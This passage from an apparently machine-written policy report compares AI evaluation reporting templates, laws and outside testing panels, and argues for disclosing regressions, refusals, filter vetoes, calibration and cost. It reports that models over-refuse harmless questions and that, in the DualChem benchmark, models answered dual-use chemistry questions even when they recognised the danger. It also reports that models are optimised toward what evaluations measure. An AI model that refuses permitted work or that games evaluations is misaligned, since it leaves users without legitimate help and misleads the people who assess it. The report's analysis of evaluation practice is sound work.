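The exclusion of filters matters most, because the same evaluation results could fill the template for both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even though their filters differ. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation is less mature for complete systems than for models, and that they found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. They have asked reviewers for suggestions.

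Anyone can write a profile for the template that adds fields or makes optional ones required, and this could make the missing numbers compulsory for some developers. A group of hospitals, for example, could require the number of correct answers lost since the previous model, the refusal rate on harmless medical questions, the calibration error and the tokens used per question. It could also add a main field for filters and vetoes. A developer that left any of these blank could not claim to conform to the hospitals' profile, and the hospitals could refuse to buy from it. This would not need a new law or NIST's permission, but only a customer with a lot of money to spend could make it work.

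### Reporting formats from researchers

Researchers have proposed shorter formats, each with a different person in mind to fill it in.

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 for developers that report tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Its three-page template covers why a test is relevant to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how people or other models performed, and what the developer concluded. Outsiders can also use it to judge a developer's report. Of the missing numbers, STREAM comes closest to covering refusals, because the template includes which safeguards were active during the test.

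In the same year, Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards, on which auditors state who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. The researchers examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest. Readers of a card for METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would learn that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but the card wouldn't have a field for any of the five numbers.

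In an EvalCard, described in the first section, the developer is meant to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric. The developer could include a test of refusals or calibration, but could also list other tests instead.

In Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, software fills in each card from a public repository, so a developer doesn't have to cooperate and an empty field appears as a gap. Formats that developers fill in voluntarily expose gaps less reliably, because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to use them. However, the basic check covers only settings, so it would flag the invented developer's missing token limit but not the 60 lost answers.

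### Laws on advanced models

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, and developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office, which can enforce the Act with fines. Customers don't normally see the full report.

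According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects what the tester meant to measure and not a fault in the test, externally valid if it also holds in real conditions, and reproducible if someone else could obtain it again.

These requirements could reveal some of the missing information. A developer would have trouble defending a zero on a biology test as internally valid if the model had refused every question. Reproducing a result requires the settings, which are often missing from public records. But the chapter is about severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, so a developer could satisfy it without mentioning that its new model had become worse at contract law or twice as expensive.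 The closest the code comes to covering cost is a form in a separate part, on transparency, that includes the computing power used in a benchmarked run. Developers have to provide that information only if the AI Office asks for it.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they release one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside testers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

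SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer could therefore violate the law by reporting a low score on a weapons test while concealing that the model had refused most of the questions. The law would not cover the same omission from a coding score.

New York's RAISE Act, which the state's attorney general enforces, takes effect on January 1, 2027 and has much the same focus on severe harm. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit can show whether a developer has kept its commitments and reported its results accurately, but it won't make the developer include a refusal rate in an announcement unless the law or the developer's own policy called for one.

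Ordinary capability claims fall under general laws against deceptive advertising. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against an omission if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision. The reported rise from 70% to 76% is true, so the commission would have to show that customers took it to mean more than that, such as that the new model could still do everything the old one did. The score alone would make a weak case, but the commission might be able to show this if the developer had also told customers that they could switch "without any loss of quality".

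### Fixed panels run by outsiders

Even without a law, an outside tester can take the choice of metric away from the developer by fixing a set of tests in advance, running it on every model and publishing every result. In the earlier example, where the new model was no better and each benchmark had a standard error of 2 points, the best six of fifteen benchmarks showed an average gain of about 1.8 points. A tester that published the average of all fifteen would show a gain of zero on average, with a standard error of 2 / √15, or about 0.5 points. The tester could also include metrics that no developer would choose to advertise. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, includes excessive token use among the 17 criteria of its Frontier Hazard Tracker.

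MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a panel of this type that NIST started in July 2026. Outside experts contribute datasets and tasks, and NIST tests models on them with common metrics and scoring. NIST keeps the data hidden so that developers can't train on it. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are for models that process both images and text.

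PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation in this programme is voluntary and that the first of four phases accepts only a few outside models. NIST warns against reading too much into the early results because the panel is still small. Participating developers can't choose the metric. They receive their own results and a comparison with other models, and if they were free to keep their results private, they could still report selectively by publishing only the favourable ones. Publicly registering every entry before the test would prevent this.

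CAISSI's partnership with the company Scale AI has produced DualChem, a benchmark that measures both models' ability to answer chemistry questions and their willingness to do so. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes its 600 questions, which have both harmless and harmful applications. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. Models did not show a pattern of refusing more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

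An ordinary accuracy table would not have shown that second finding, which is a good reason to record answers and refusals together. But the finding covers only chemistry and comes from Scale, which built the test. Scale also sells data and evaluations to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025, so it isn't neutral. The questions are kept secret so that they aren't used in training, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key for the kind of errors that earlier audits have found in other benchmarks.

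Government testers sometimes get much better access to models than the public does. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the NIST centre, under its earlier name, signed agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so those results don't describe the product customers receive. Some testing can also take place in classified settings, where even a clear regression might never become public.

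### The case against mandatory fields

Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation takes time and money and may delay a release, and that long documents are harder to read and keep up to date. They also note that good records save work later, because staff can find information instead of reconstructing it. Many companies have told NIST that a common standard would reduce their effort.

Reporting the five numbers discussed here takes little extra work. The invented developer already had its count of 100 refusals and its $250 bill, since any competent harness records both. To count the lost answers, it needed the old model's answers, which would cost $100 to regenerate if nobody had saved them. Calibration would require one more instruction in each prompt, and vetoes would require a log from the filter. Proving that nothing had got worse in twenty subjects would cost far more, as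 calculated in the previous section, but a rule could require developers to report a number without requiring them to prove that it is good.

Small companies could still struggle to do this for dozens of benchmarks, so a rule could apply only to scores that a developer chooses to advertise. NIST's template allows for this, because a profile can require a field under stated conditions. A developer that advertised one score would then have to report five numbers for that test and none for its other tests. But some developers might respond by advertising fewer scores.

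Developers have better reason to keep some results secret than others. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that information which helps a customer judge a model can also help an attacker. A refusal rate on harmless questions gives an attacker very little, but a table showing which kinds of dangerous request most often got past a filter could be quite useful, and should probably go to a regulator or a trusted tester rather than be published. SB 53 offers a workable compromise. Developers may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive information in the documents they publish, but they must explain why as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

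It is harder to stop developers from meeting a reporting requirement with uninformative figures. A developer that had to publish a refusal rate could measure it on a thousand obviously harmless requests and report 0%. It could also publish a percentage change without either of the underlying rates, as Anthropic did with the blocks on Claude Fable 5.2. NFHA says that developers often optimise their models for whatever an evaluation framework measures. Rules can prevent the crudest tricks by requiring the rate, the number of questions and a link to the test set, but they can't ensure that the questions resemble a customer's work. An outside panel with hidden questions is a better safeguard, provided that someone other than the developer pays for it and publishes the results.

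For each number, the table lists the closest requirement or request in each instrument. "None" means the instrument has no specific field or duty for that number.

| Instrument | Regressions | Refusals | Vetoes | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, voluntary) | Item-level results, as a suggestion | No separate practice | No separate practice | None | Limits on spending during the test |
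| International Network's guide (voluntary) | Same scoring for every model | Log of prompt changes made to reduce them | Outside its scope | For the grader only | The tester's budget |
| NIST AI 300-1, default profile (draft, voluntary) | Optional change log | Optional description of training | Filters outside its scope | None | How users pay |
| STREAM (voluntary) | None | Safeguards active during the test | None | None | None |
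| Audit Cards (voluntary) | None | None | None | None | None |
| EvalCards (voluntary) | None | If the developer lists such a test | None | If the developer lists such a test | None |
| Evaluation Cards (filled in by software) | None | None | None | None | Token limit, not tokens used |
| EU Code of Practice (for signatories) | If relevant to a severe risk | If relevant to a severe risk | If relevant to a severe risk | None | Computing power for a benchmarked run, on request |
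| SB 53 and the RAISE Act (binding) | If relevant to a catastrophic risk | If relevant to a catastrophic risk | If relevant to a catastrophic risk | None | None |
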